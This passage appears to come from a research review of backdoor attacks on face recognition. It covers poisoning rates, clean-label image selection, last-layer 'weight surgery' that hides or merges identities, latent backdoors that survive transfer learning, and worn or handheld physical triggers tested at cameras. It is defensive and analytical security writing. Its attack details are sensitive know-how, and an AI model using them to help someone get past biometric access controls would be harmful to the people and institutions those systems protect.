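In the poison-label version of the attack, Le Roux and colleagues put the trigger on random images and shuffled their names, so the trigger was not tied to any one person. On IRSE50, MobileFaceNet and ResNet50, the triggered faces matched normally enrolled people in at most 0.1% of attempts, often less than in runs where the attack had failed. But when the researchers reused these models for All-to-One attacks, 95.5% to 100% of triggered pairs matched. Training had probably moved all triggered faces to the same part of the embedding space, far from everyone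 else. An attacker therefore doesn't need to put the poisoned images under one name, and a limit on the number of images per person would not catch this variant.

An older experiment seems to contradict the poor Master Face results, but it used a different kind of network. In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), Guo, Tondi and Barni made one person's face match any other. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a poison rate of 1% gave a success rate above 90%, with 94% accuracy on clean data. Their system was a Siamese network, which takes two photographs and outputs whether they show the same person. Such a network can learn to output a match whenever the master face appears, without having to place that face's embedding near everyone else's. Guo and colleagues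 also assumed that the attacker trains the network.

### How few images are enough

To find the poison rate at which All-to-One poisoning fails, Le Roux and colleagues repeated the poison-label attack on MobileFaceNet with the patch, lowering the rate step by step. The success rates in the table are theirs. The other columns follow from the dataset size and the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes before each weight update (1,024 in these experiments).

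| Poison rate | Poisoned images in 5.8 million | Average per batch | Batches with none | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 290,000 | 51 | practically 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 58,000 | 10 | practically 0% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 29,000 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.1% | 5,800 | 1.0 | 36% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.05% | 2,900 | 0.5 | 60% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 580 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.4–4.2% |

The 5% rate in the main experiments was thus a hundred times higher than necessary. The attack fails somewhere between 2,900 and 580 poisoned images. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the extractor forgets the trigger during batches without poisoned images, and that at the lowest rate it forgets too much before the next poisoned image appears.

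The arithmetic only partly supports this. At 0.05%, three in five batches contain no poisoned image, yet the backdoor works almost perfectly, so gaps alone do not prevent learning. The length of the gaps would have to make the difference. On average, a batch with at least one poisoned image comes along every 2.5 batches at 0.05% and every ten at 0.01%. The extractor might forget the trigger over ten batches but not over two or three, but the experiment cannot confirm this because lowering the poison rate also cut the number of poisoned images to a fifth. With only 580 examples, the extractor may never have learned the rule they share, and may have treated them like the ordinary labelling mistakes in any large collection.

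A further experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the 580 images and changing the batch size. A batch of 8,192 would contain 0.8 poisoned images on average, more than the 0.5 that was enough before. The backdoor should then return if forgetting is the cause, but still fail if the total number of poisoned images is. However, the developer would have to adjust other training settings for such large batches.

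Until someone runs that test, 0.05% is a poor safety limit because it comes from one architecture, one trigger and one set of training settings. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded with 50 images among 600,000, or 0.008%, slightly less than the rate at which MobileFaceNet failed to learn the backdoor. They attacked closed-set systems with different data, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that a percentage measured on one system is weak evidence about another.

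An attacker who buys expired domains could reach these rates. Carlini and colleagues estimate that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.17% of the images in VGG Face, more than three times the lowest rate that worked on MobileFaceNet. The comparison is rough because VGG Face is less than half the size of MS1MV2, and the images the attacker controlled would be labeled with many different people's names. Poisoning under many names has worked for All-to-One attacks, but Le Roux and colleagues tested it only at a poisoning rate of 5%.

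### Poisoning without false names

An attacker who has taken over one actor's fan site, or who supplies only their own photographs, can alter pictures of just one person. If the poisoning is clean-label, meaning that each altered photo keeps its correct name, a reviewer who compares faces with names will find no mistake, but the attack is much less effective. The person is still recognizable in a photo with a patch added, so the extractor can place the photo correctly from facial features, and training does little to make it learn the patch.

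This is one reason for the weak clean-label results in the table of extractors, and the small number of poisoned images is probably another. Le Roux and colleagues define the poison rate as a share of the whole training set, but no one person's pictures make up 30% of MS1MV2, so the clean-label rate presumably means 30% of the target's own pictures. The average person in the dataset has 68 pictures, so about 20 would be poisoned, far fewer than the 580 with which the poison-label attack failed.

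The better results with the wave are weaker evidence of a learned backdoor than they seem. In tests of complete systems, a clean MobileFaceNet extractor matched 89.6% of pairs of different people when both faces had the wave, and the clean-label version matched 92.2%. The tests used different pictures, but most of the effect evidently comes from the wave itself, which hides the differences between faces. The same caution applies to a third trigger, a mask pattern. It reached 100% in a clean-label run on MobileFaceNet, but a mask of the same type matched 97.1% of pairs on the clean extractor. The small patch has no such effect on a clean network, so the 100% success of poison-label training with the patch is much better evidence of a learned backdoor.

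Dao and colleagues compared false and correct labels in a closed-set classifier of 100 people. When they added about 30 photos of one person in sunglasses to the training data under another person's name, the classifier misidentified the first person as the second in 99.5% of later attempts with sunglasses. When they instead added correctly labelled photos of the second person in sunglasses, the attack never succeeded.

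Clean-label attackers can make their attacks more effective by choosing which pictures to alter. Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, studied a supplier who provides the images for only one class and knows nothing about the other classes or the model. Their example is a face recogniser for which each user supplies their own photos. They reasoned that poison-label attacks work well because the poisoned images are hard to classify from their natural features, so they looked for similarly hard images within the target class. They used a public pretrained network to turn each picture into an embedding, then selected the pictures that lay farthest from their 50 nearest neighbours. For a face, these might be photos in bad light or from an unusual angle. The trigger is more useful to the network in such pictures because their natural features are less help in identifying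 the class.

The main tests in *Wicked Oddities* used general image classifiers. On CIFAR10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, they added a patch to 10% of one class, or 1% of the whole dataset. The patch made a ResNet18 network give the target class in 45.0% of attempts when the poisoned pictures were chosen at random, and in 91.7% when they were selected. At half that poison rate, selection raised success from 30.8% to 86.2%. For a wave trigger, the paper's 2024 version reports accuracy between 94% and 95% on clean images. Another experiment used a trigger optimised for clean-label use and 25 poisoned images. Its success rate was 13.1% with the easiest pictures, 56.2% with random ones and 89.7% with the hardest.

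Selection does not make every attack effective. On a set of traffic signs, it raised the patch's success rate only from 5.8% to 10.9% and the wave's from 48.1% to 57.1%. All these networks were classifiers with a fixed list of classes, so the results do not show that one person's selected photos could plant an All-to-One backdoor in an extractor trained on 85,000 people. Defenders who hold the images can also compute the same distances and inspect the most unusual pictures first.

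Dao and colleagues went further and altered the target's photos without adding a visible trigger. They computed faint changes to about 30 correctly labelled photos that pushed the network during training in the same direction as mislabelled photos of the impostor in sunglasses would. After the developer retrained the whole network, the impostor in sunglasses passed for the target in 66% to 99% of attempts, depending on the variant. This attacker needs to know much more than the one in *Wicked Oddities*, including the training data and the network's architecture. In a parallel test on animal pictures, changes computed for one architecture succeeded in less than 3% of attempts on any other, but changes computed against several architectures together worked on all of them to some degree.

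## Can a backdoor arrive inside a pretrained model?

A developer whose training images are all clean can still get a backdoor by downloading someone else's pretrained model. The supplier can plant it while training the model or add it afterwards by editing a few weights. If the developer then retrains part of the model, whether the backdoor survives depends mainly on which layers change.

### Suppliers who control the training

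Whoever trains a model chooses the loss function as well as the images. Voth and colleagues planted their All-to-One backdoor using a loss they call Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from the Technical University of Darmstadt, gives an earlier account of the method.

The objective has one term that keeps the network's behaviour normal on faces without the trigger and another that produces the false match on faces with it. The second term would not be enough by itself, because the network could satisfy it by moving every face into the region meant for triggered ones, which would make all faces match each other.

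Voth and colleagues tested the method on two large datasets and several face recognition systems, using physical and digital triggers. Dane describes it as highly effective against open-set systems.

They needed a new loss because the older, classifier-style attack had failed. In that attack, they trained classifiers to distinguish 5 to 100 people, with some triggered images in the training data, and then compared faces the classifiers had never seen. The table shows the results for 100 people and a trigger of digitally added sunglasses, tested on Labeled Faces in the Wild. FaceNet, ArcFace, MagFace and QMagFace are published recognition methods, and FMR is the false match rate.

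| Recogniser | Same-person pairs rejected (FMR 1 in 1,000) | Triggered faces that missed the target (FMR 1 in 1,000) | Same-person pairs rejected (FMR 1 in 10) | Triggered faces that missed the target (FMR 1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 57.5% | 81.1% | 12.9% | 10.6% |
| ArcFace | 59.1% | 29.5% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| MagFace | 77.3% | 93.1% | 20.8% | 34.7% |
| QMagFace | 75.6% | 92.7% | 17.0% | 26.3% |

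At a false match rate of one in a thousand, these networks rejected more than half of all genuine pairs. Le Roux and colleagues' clean ResNet50 extractor rejected 5.8% at the same rate, though on a different test set. The trigger looks more effective in the last column, where the threshold is so loose that a system would accept one stranger in ten even without it.

In a few cases the backdoor worked but the network failed at ordinary face recognition. With a hat as the trigger and an ArcFace network trained on 25 people, only 10.2% of triggered faces failed to match the target at a false match rate of one in a thousand, but the network rejected 66.7% of genuine pairs.

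Le Roux and colleagues later succeeded where these attempts failed, and they needed only poisoned data. The difference is probably that they started from good extractors and continued to train them on 85,000 people. A network that only has to separate 100 people can do so with a few features, and nothing in its training preserves the many others it would need to tell strangers apart.

Voth and colleagues reported error rates that fit this explanation. With the sunglasses trigger, the ArcFace network rejected 97.5% of genuine pairs after training on 5 people, 90.2% after 10 and 67.2% after 25. The rate was 42.9% for 75 people but 59.1% for 100, so the number of people is probably not the only cause. Training on the same people without altered images would show how much of the damage comes from the poisoning.

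Ordinary training on poisoned data also balances clean images against altered ones, which limits what a special loss adds. An attacker who supplies only data can shift that balance only through the poison rate, while one who runs the training can set it directly and measure the result before publishing the model.

Master Face attacks have not worked even when the attacker controls the loss. In some unsuccessful runs, Le Roux and colleagues added a term to the large-margin loss that penalized the average distance between clean and triggered embeddings.

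One reason is geometric. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2, or about 1.414, apart. If the embeddings of a triggered face and 1,000 people are all perpendicular to one another, the triggered face's average distance from the people is 1.414. Moving it exactly onto one person's embedding lowers that average only to 1.413. The penalty therefore gives training almost no indication of where to move the triggered face. The penalty would fall much further if everyone's embeddings moved closer together, but the large-margin loss pushes them apart.

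### Editing the last layer

An attacker can also add a backdoor without any training by editing an extractor's last layer, the matrix that turns the previous layer's output into the embedding. Zehavi and colleagues call this method "weight surgery". The attacker doesn't need to know who will enrol.

The method is easiest to picture with embeddings of three numbers instead of 512. If all of them have length 1, every photograph is a point on a globe, and the photographs of one person form a small cluster. Suppose Anna's cluster surrounds the north pole. The attacker flattens the globe by moving every point straight up or down onto the plane of the equator. This operation is a projection along Anna's mean direction. If *x* is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the projection of an embedding *v* is

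$$P_x v = v-(v\cdot x)\,x$$

With *x* = (0, 0, 1), the formula replaces the third number with zero. Two photos of Anna might have the embeddings (0.17, 0, 0.98) and (−0.17, 0, 0.98), which are 20° apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.94. The projection turns them into (0.17, 0, 0) and (−0.17, 0, 0), which point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1. These vectors are very short, but the matcher compares only their directions.

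Ben's cluster is on the equator. Two of his photos, at (0.98, 0.17, 0) and (0.98, −0.17, 0), do not move at all, so they still match. Other people, between the equator and the pole, move a little. For two embeddings at the same latitude φ, Zehavi and colleagues derive

$$1-\cos(v_1,v_2)=\cos^2\!\varphi\,\big[1-\cos(P_xv_1,P_xv_2)\big]$$

Near the pole, cos²φ is close to zero, so a small difference between two photos becomes a large one. At latitude 80°, where Anna's photos lie, cos²φ is 0.03, and the difference grows about 33 times. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost always very close to the equator. The average value of cos²φ is 511/512, and the difference grows by only about 0.2%, so hiding Anna hardly affects anyone else.

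The extra dimensions also make the attack more reliable. On the flattened globe, Anna's photos point in all directions around a circle, and some pairs would still match by chance. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. For example, if Anna's photos lie 30° from the centre of her cluster, two of them typically have a cosine of about 0.75. The projection removes the part they share and leaves a cosine near 0.

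Zehavi and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small network that represents each image of a handwritten digit by three numbers. When they projected these representations along the direction of one digit, that digit's images scattered around the whole circle, while images of the other nine digits stayed reasonably well clustered.

The attacker can use the same operation to merge two people by projecting along the difference between their mean directions. Suppose the centre of Anna's cluster is now at (1, 0, 0), Ben's at (0, 1, 0) and Carla's at (0, 0, 1). Projecting along the difference between Anna and Ben, (1, −1, 0), moves both of them to (0.5, 0.5, 0) and leaves Carla where she was. On the globe, the attacker turns it until Anna is directly above Ben and then flattens it.

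The merged cluster is wider than the two original ones. If two photos of Anna had a cosine of 0.75 before the projection, they would have about 0.6 afterwards. A photo of Anna and one of Ben would also have about 0.6, so some pairs would fall below the threshold. To compensate, Zehavi and colleagues also stretch the space along the direction that the two people now share, which in this example brings the cosine back to 0.75.

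A projection is a matrix, so the attacker can multiply it into the last layer without adding anything to the network. The layer keeps its size, but its rank falls by one, and a defender can test for that drop.

Zehavi and colleagues tried both attacks on FaceNet, using two sets of published weights. They measured ordinary accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and on SLLFW, a harder version in which the pairs of different people look alike. Each row summarises 100 attacks of each type on randomly chosen people.

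| Training data, test set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after hiding one person | Hiding succeeds | Accuracy after merging two people | Merging succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

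The test set matters because the researchers used it to choose the threshold. The lookalike pairs in SLLFW require a stricter threshold, which makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common, so merging becomes harder and hiding becomes easier. Raising the threshold to keep impostors out of a building would give some protection against a merged pair, but raising it for a watch list would help a hidden person.

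Hiding the ten celebrities mentioned earlier worked about as often as hiding random people, and accuracy on other people fell by at most 0.10 percentage points.

The researchers also tested merging on four pairs of celebrities who look very different. The altered model matched pictures of Morgan Freeman with pictures of Scarlett Johansson in 98.47% of attempts, and the other three pairs reached at least 98.14%. These rates are higher than the average for random pairs, so looking different does not protect people from this attack. With all four pairs merged in one model, success ranged from 97.91% to 99.07%, and accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.98%.

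A merged backdoor works without anyone wearing a trigger. Asking travellers to take off their hats and glasses at a border check would stop many of the backdoors described earlier, but not this one. However, the attacker must choose the people in advance and have pictures of them, so an accomplice recruited after the model is published cannot use the backdoor.

FaceNet is an older design than the extractors Le Roux and colleagues attacked. The geometry should carry over, because large-margin training also produces narrow clusters that are nearly perpendicular to each other, but success rates could differ, especially for merging at the strict thresholds of an access gate.

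Retraining could also undo the surgery. The earlier layers of the altered model still carry the information that distinguishes the hidden person, and only the last layer discards it. A developer who retrains the last layer on suitable faces might therefore restore some of what the projection removed. The attacker's cover story, that the model has already been fine-tuned, makes such retraining less likely.

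### What remains after retraining

*Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) explains that developers who adapt a pretrained network to a new task, a practice called transfer learning, usually freeze the encoder or adjust it only slightly. This preserves most of the supplier's weights, along with any backdoor in them.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, showed how a backdoor could pass through this process. They call the published network the teacher and the adapted one the student. An attacker may want to target a company's employee, but a teacher trained on celebrities has no output for that person. The developer will also replace the teacher's final layer, which would remove any backdoor that depends on it.

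Yao and colleagues solved both problems by altering the teacher so that, at an internal layer, any face with the trigger produced nearly the same output as the victim's face. They call this a latent backdoor because it has no effect on recognition until a developer adds the victim to a student model. If the developer leaves the altered layers unchanged, all later layers receive nearly the same input for a stranger with the trigger as for the victim. An accurate student will therefore identify both as the victim, however the developer trains the later layers.

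In the main face experiment, the teacher was VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained on 2.6 million images of 2,600 people. To create the student, the developer retrained only the last two layers to recognise 65 other people. The trigger was a square covering 4% of the picture. The attack succeeded in 100% of attempts with 45 photos of the victim, and in 92.4% on average with a single photo.

The backdoor reduced the student's ordinary accuracy from 97.4% with a clean teacher to 91.8% with the altered one. Yao and colleagues consider these figures comparable, but a developer who tried both teachers would probably choose the clean one. With only the altered teacher, a developer might blame the lower accuracy on the small training set.

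In another experiment, the attacker wanted to impersonate a future president without knowing who would win. The researchers collected ten low-resolution photos of each of nine political leaders from Google. They trained the student on frames from YouTube videos of members of Congress, so the attacker and the developer used different pictures. A backdoor for one politician worked in 99.8% of attempts. The success rate stayed close to 100% with up to three politicians in the same teacher and fell to 60% with all nine.

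Yao and colleagues had attached the trigger to the 14th layer, and the attack's success rate dropped to 0% when the developer retrained any earlier layer. Retraining the whole network is therefore an effective defence against this backdoor, but it needs more data. With the small training set in the experiment, the student model's accuracy on ordinary inputs fell as the developer retrained more layers.

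These students were closed-set classifiers. A developer who builds an open-set system can use a downloaded extractor without retraining it, which leaves any All-to-One backdoor in it intact. A backdoor can also persist when a developer freezes a face encoder and uses it for other tasks. In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in face encoders trained without labels, and it carried over to classifiers of race, emotion and age built on the frozen encoders.

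Recent work on general image recognition has weakened the assumption that retraining every layer removes a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that become active only after a developer retrains a downloaded encoder on clean data. It reports that when the developer retrains the whole network, the success rate of older attacks often falls to between 1% and 3%, while that of its own attack reaches up to 97%.

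In one test, the attacker and the developer used different collections of aerial and satellite photographs. The attacker wanted the retrained network to label other scenes as car parks. With a ResNet50 encoder, the trigger caused this for 87.5% of the other scenes, compared with 17.9% for the best older attack with a chosen target and 0.1% for the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues. The retrained network classified 89.0% of ordinary pictures correctly.

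The new attack's advantage was much smaller on microscope images of tissue, where the attacker wanted the answer "no tumour". With the same type of encoder, the new attack changed 71.8% of the tumour images to that answer, while two older attacks changed 58.3% and 63.3%. Full retraining therefore did not reliably remove even the older backdoors. Having only two possible answers may have made it easier for a backdoor to survive.

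The attacker in *Poison-then-Hide* must guess the developer's task and obtain similar images of the target class. A supplier of a face extractor can easily guess the task. The target class is harder to carry over to a face extractor, because these experiments used classifiers with a fixed list of answers, and an open-set extractor has no such list. The 97% figure is therefore a reason to doubt that retraining will always remove a backdoor, but it does not predict how often an All-to-One backdoor would survive in a face extractor.

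Le Roux and colleagues attribute their failure at the lowest poison rate to forgetting. If they are right, retraining all layers on clean faces for a long time might erase an All-to-One backdoor, but a network that has learned its trigger thoroughly could take much longer to forget it.

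## Do triggers work on real people in front of a camera?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers added the trigger to an image file. An impostor at an access gate has to wear or hold the trigger instead, and its angle, distance and brightness vary from one picture to the next. Most objects worn on the face have worked for real people in more than 80% of attempts, but those tests used small closed-set recognisers and photos much like the training images. When conditions changed, the success rate often dropped steeply.

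### Seven objects and ten volunteers

For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), Wenger, Passananti and colleagues photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos, a piece of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 photos with a phone, indoors and outdoors, and 2,670 show someone wearing one of the objects. Chen, Liu and colleagues had tried real glasses as a trigger in 2017, but Wenger and colleagues describe those results as mixed and based on few images.

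The attacker in this study can add photos to the training data but has no other control over training. For each object, the researchers labelled photos of volunteers wearing it with one target person's name, and added enough of these photos to make up 25% of the training data. They took three networks already trained on large public face collections, replaced the final layer of each and retrained the last two layers to recognise the ten volunteers. Each volunteer served as the target in turn. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the accuracy on ordinary photos in brackets.

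| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

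Networks trained without poisoned photos were 99% to 100% accurate. They identified 10% of the triggered photos as the target, presumably because one volunteer in ten was the target. Wenger and colleagues call the loss of accuracy from the backdoor negligible, which is true of the sunglasses, but the dots and tattoos lowered the accuracy of DenseNet and ResNet50 by 7 to 10 percentage points. A developer with a clean model for comparison would notice that drop. Four existing defences worked poorly against these backdoors, although Raj and colleagues have since designed a test for worn triggers.

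### Why the earrings failed

The 85% success rate for earrings on DenseNet is misleading, because that network recognised only 63% of ordinary faces. Wenger and colleagues found that networks poisoned with earrings tended to mistake people without earrings for the target. They believe these networks linked the target's name to facial features that happened to appear in the poisoned photos. More poisoning did not solve the problem. When 40% of the training images showed earrings, VGG16 reached a success rate of 80%, but its accuracy fell to 75%.

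Size cannot explain the earrings' failure, since the tattoos are about as small. To test position, the researchers moved the earring with image editing and trained new networks for each position. The earring worked less often the further it was from the centre of the face. At the centre, it had a 99% success rate on VGG16, with no loss of accuracy. The better triggers worked less often when moved off the face. Sunglasses at the neck worked in 81% of attempts instead of 99%, and a bandana there in 72% instead of 98%.

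On DenseNet, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time with sunglasses at the neck, but accuracy dropped from 98% to 82%. A poorly placed trigger can therefore still work, but in these tests it usually damaged the network enough for a routine test to reveal a problem. A network poisoned with an earring trigger still relied mainly on facial features, according to maps of the image regions that most influenced its answer. Unnervik and colleagues had similar difficulty with digital triggers outside the face. In a complete system, the alignment step may also crop out much of an earring or scarf before the extractor receives the picture.

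### Weaker attackers and poorer pictures

An attacker who supplies photos to a shared dataset would rarely control the photos of everyone in it. To imitate this, Wenger and colleagues added their ten volunteers to 65 public figures from PubFig and chose the target from the public figures. Only a quarter of the volunteers' photos contained the trigger. On VGG16, sunglasses still worked in 100% of attempts, the filled-in tattoo in 99%, the bandana in 98% and the outline tattoo in 97%. The success rate fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the white tape. In further tests with up to 500 people, it stayed above 95% for sunglasses and the bandana.

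An attacker can create a backdoor without photos of people wearing the trigger object. The researchers photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, pasted them onto ordinary portraits and trained networks on the edited images. Volunteers wearing the real objects then activated the backdoor about as often as edited test pictures did. Someone who takes over an expired web address, one of the supply routes described earlier, can therefore add the trigger to the portraits that used to be there without photographing the people in them.

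Poor image quality gave little protection against the attack. When Wenger and colleagues blurred, compressed or added noise to the test photos, sunglasses and the bandana often still triggered the backdoor, even as the network started misidentifying ordinary faces. With some of the smaller objects, the attack's success rate fell along with the network's accuracy. In a separate small test, the researchers filmed participants wearing the bandana in a new place with a different phone, and the backdoor worked on 95% of the faces taken from the videos.

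Objects similar to a worn trigger can activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves and headbands, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more specific. The other accessories activated it in 20% of cases on average, and only one of 15 different pairs of sunglasses ever did, apparently because three volunteers wore glasses in their ordinary photos. After the researchers removed these three from the training data, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Such accidents could make a developer suspicious, especially if the model identifies people in different hats as the same person.

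These success rates may not hold at a border gate, because the networks were closed-set classifiers and the volunteers who wore the object in the test had also worn it in the poisoned training photos. A network could therefore have partly learned that Ben in sunglasses is Anna, without learning that a stranger in sunglasses is Anna too. The poison rate of 25%, which looks unrealistic, is high mainly because the dataset was tiny, with about 140 poisoned photos and 430 clean ones. Le Roux and colleagues' extractor failed to learn a digital patch from 580 poisoned images among 5.8 million, so the small number of poisoned photos isn't reassuring or alarming by itself.

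### Smiles, filters and make-up

*FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) used facial expressions as triggers. A guard can ask a traveller to take off sunglasses and a bandana, but is less likely to object to a smile. The experiment used existing photos of celebrities from the CelebA dataset, so the expressions were real, but nobody posed for it or tried to pass a camera.

They trained a network to recognise ten people and tested each expression on just ten photos. When the poison rate rose from 33% to 50%, the number of photos in which the trigger worked went from seven to nine for a smile, seven to six for narrowed eyes, four to seven for arched eyebrows and three to eight for a slightly open mouth. The apparent decline for narrowed eyes is a difference of one photo.

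The correctly labelled training photos in the experiment showed people who were not smiling, so the network could associate a smile with the target. In ordinary use, many people smile at cameras, and the model would match them all to the target. A developer who tested it on a normal mixture of portraits would probably notice the errors at once. An attacker could train the network not to respond to ordinary smiles, but would then need a more unusual expression that an impostor could reproduce reliably.

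Sarkar and colleagues also tested filters from FaceApp, a photo-editing app, that make a face look older or younger, or add a smile or make-up. They used a One-to-One attack on a network that recognised ten celebrities, and all the triggered pictures were edited files. At a poison rate of 15%, success ranged from 68% for the make-up filter to 95% for the younger look. Such a trigger could be used against a service that accepts uploaded pictures, such as a dating site that checks profile photos, but not in front of a live camera, because people cannot apply the filter to their own faces.

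Make-up is a more plausible trigger because people can wear it. But Sun, Jing and colleagues (2024) added it with software in the main experiments of *MakeupAttack*. They trained a separate network to transfer make-up from a reference picture to another face, and altered 10% of the training images this way. Across three types of classifier, the average success rate was 96.0% for 62 people from PubFig and 99.8% for 270 people from VGGFace2. Accuracy on ordinary faces hardly changed.

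These results show that a network can learn a subtle change spread over the face, but not that a person could create the same look with real cosmetics. The software adapts the make-up to each photograph, whereas an impostor would have to reproduce it by hand, and the lighting might alter the colours too much.

### Distance, angle and light

Xue, He and colleagues (2021) say in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* that Wenger and colleagues tested only ideal conditions, with people facing the camera from a suitable distance and test photos that closely resembled the poisoned ones. The successful video test is partial evidence against this objection, but it covered one trigger and few people.

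Xue and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 pictures of 100 people from YouTube videos. They then photographed an attacker wearing black-framed glasses or a black sticker, in easy conditions and in difficult ones that combined changes of angle, distance and lighting. They left the poisoned training images unchanged in one version of the attack, and in the other, called PTB, randomly varied the images' apparent distance, angle, rotation, brightness and noise throughout training. The table shows average success rates for five victims, with 20 photos in each setting.

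| Trigger | Easy, images unchanged | Easy, with PTB | Difficult, images unchanged | Difficult, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Square on the chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |
| Triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |

The unchanged images produced a backdoor that rarely worked outside easy conditions, and adding more of them did not make up for their lack of variety. In a test with one victim and 50 poisoned images (0.5% of the training set), the backdoor succeeded in difficult conditions 15% of the time without PTB and 90% of the time with it.

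PTB changes the images at every training step, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do. However, many developers routinely rotate, shift or brighten their training images to make a network more accurate, and this could give such an attacker some of the same benefit. Wenger and colleagues rotated their training images by up to 30° and shifted them slightly, which may be one reason their bandana trigger still worked on video.

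This is better evidence of how triggers work in front of a camera than any edited picture, but it is still limited. Xue and colleagues do not say how many people wore the triggers, and they do not report results separately for each difficult condition. The 5% to 11% success rates could be due mainly to steep angles or mainly to lighting. Steep angles would matter little at a gate where people face the camera, but lighting would matter a great deal.

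### A sticky note and a printed pattern

Le Roux and colleagues tested a handheld trigger, a beige sticky note, on a complete system with an open-set extractor, which is closer to how a border gate works. They pasted 20 photos of the note, taken at different angles, into training images to plant an All-to-One backdoor in a MobileFaceNet extractor. In digital tests, pictures of different people with the note matched in 100% of attempts.

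The researchers then photographed ten people holding a real note in front of a webcam, nine times over two days. The survival rate, meaning the share of attempts that passed all three of the detector, the antispoofer and the matcher, was about 70% for pairs of pictures from the same day and about 20% for pairs from different days.

The 100% digital figure is for the extractor alone, while the 70% also counts failures at the detector and antispoofer, so the difference does not show how much the camera weakened the backdoor. Comparing 70% with 20% is fairer because the system stayed the same. Le Roux and colleagues attribute this drop to changes in the setting, such as the lighting. Each day had only slightly more than 50 pairs, so chance alone could have moved the 70% by more than ten percentage points in either direction.

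The lower figure is more relevant to most All-to-One attacks, because the accomplice usually enrols well before the impostor arrives. Still, a 20% chance would be serious at a gate that allows repeated attempts. Five independent attempts would give a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting through at least once. Real attempts within a few minutes would share lighting and a camera, so they would probably tend to succeed or fail together.

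Small changes to the note also defeated the attack. It failed when a hand or pen marks covered two or more sides of the note, when someone crossed the note out or drew a large circle on it, and when squeezing the paper made the light fall unevenly on it. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the backdoor needs clean edges and large beige areas. An impostor who has practised holding the note properly still cannot control the light at the gate.

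A printed pattern worked better when the backdoor was in the detector. Le Roux and colleagues trained some detectors to report a face wherever a certain square pattern appeared, so the rest of the system computes an embedding from the square. If an accomplice enrols with the printed square and an impostor later shows the same one, the matcher compares two images of the same pattern. With patterns printed on white paper, the survival rate was above 95%. The pattern probably worked better because it fills the whole crop, whereas a crop with the sticky note also includes a face, which differs between the accomplice and the impostor.

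Another detector backdoor was less reliable. Its trigger makes the detector put the eyes and mouth in the wrong places, so the alignment step distorts the face. In the camera test, the detector's output flickered between correct and wrong positions, and the researchers did not calculate a survival rate.

### Gates, streets and the missing tests

The effect of pose depends on where the camera is. At an access gate, people stand still and face the lens, and an impostor has good reason to do the same. These conditions resemble Xue and colleagues' easy setting, in which even the simpler attack succeeded in about nine out of ten attempts. A street camera films people from above, at varying distances and often in poor light, so a trigger learned from frontal portraits would probably fail much more often.

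Lighting is a problem for the attacker even at a gate, particularly in an All-to-One attack. A closed-set network only has to recognise the trigger in one new picture, because its final layer already has an output for the target. In an open-set system, the trigger has to produce similar embeddings in two pictures, one from enrolment and one from the later attempt. A change of light or camera between the two can make the embeddings less similar, as probably happened with the sticky note.

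None of these studies measured the effects of light, angle and distance separately, or tested enrolment on one type of camera followed by an attempt on another. All the successful tests with objects worn on the face used closed-set recognisers, while the open-set test used a note held in the hand. It is therefore unclear how often a stranger in ordinary sunglasses would match an accomplice who had enrolled in the same pair weeks earlier. The studies also didn't measure how often innocent people in similar sunglasses would match that accomplice, although those false matches could be the first sign of the backdoor that an operator notices.

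## Can one compromised component defeat the whole system?

In simulations, one compromised component can defeat the whole system, even if it is not the extractor. The extractor computes an embedding of whatever picture the earlier stages pass on. If a backdoored detector passes on a printed pattern or a tilted face, even a clean extractor may return an embedding that matches the wrong person. If a backdoored antispoofer mistakes a printed portrait for a live face, the extractor will correctly recognise the person in the portrait. Testing only the extractor would not reveal either problem.

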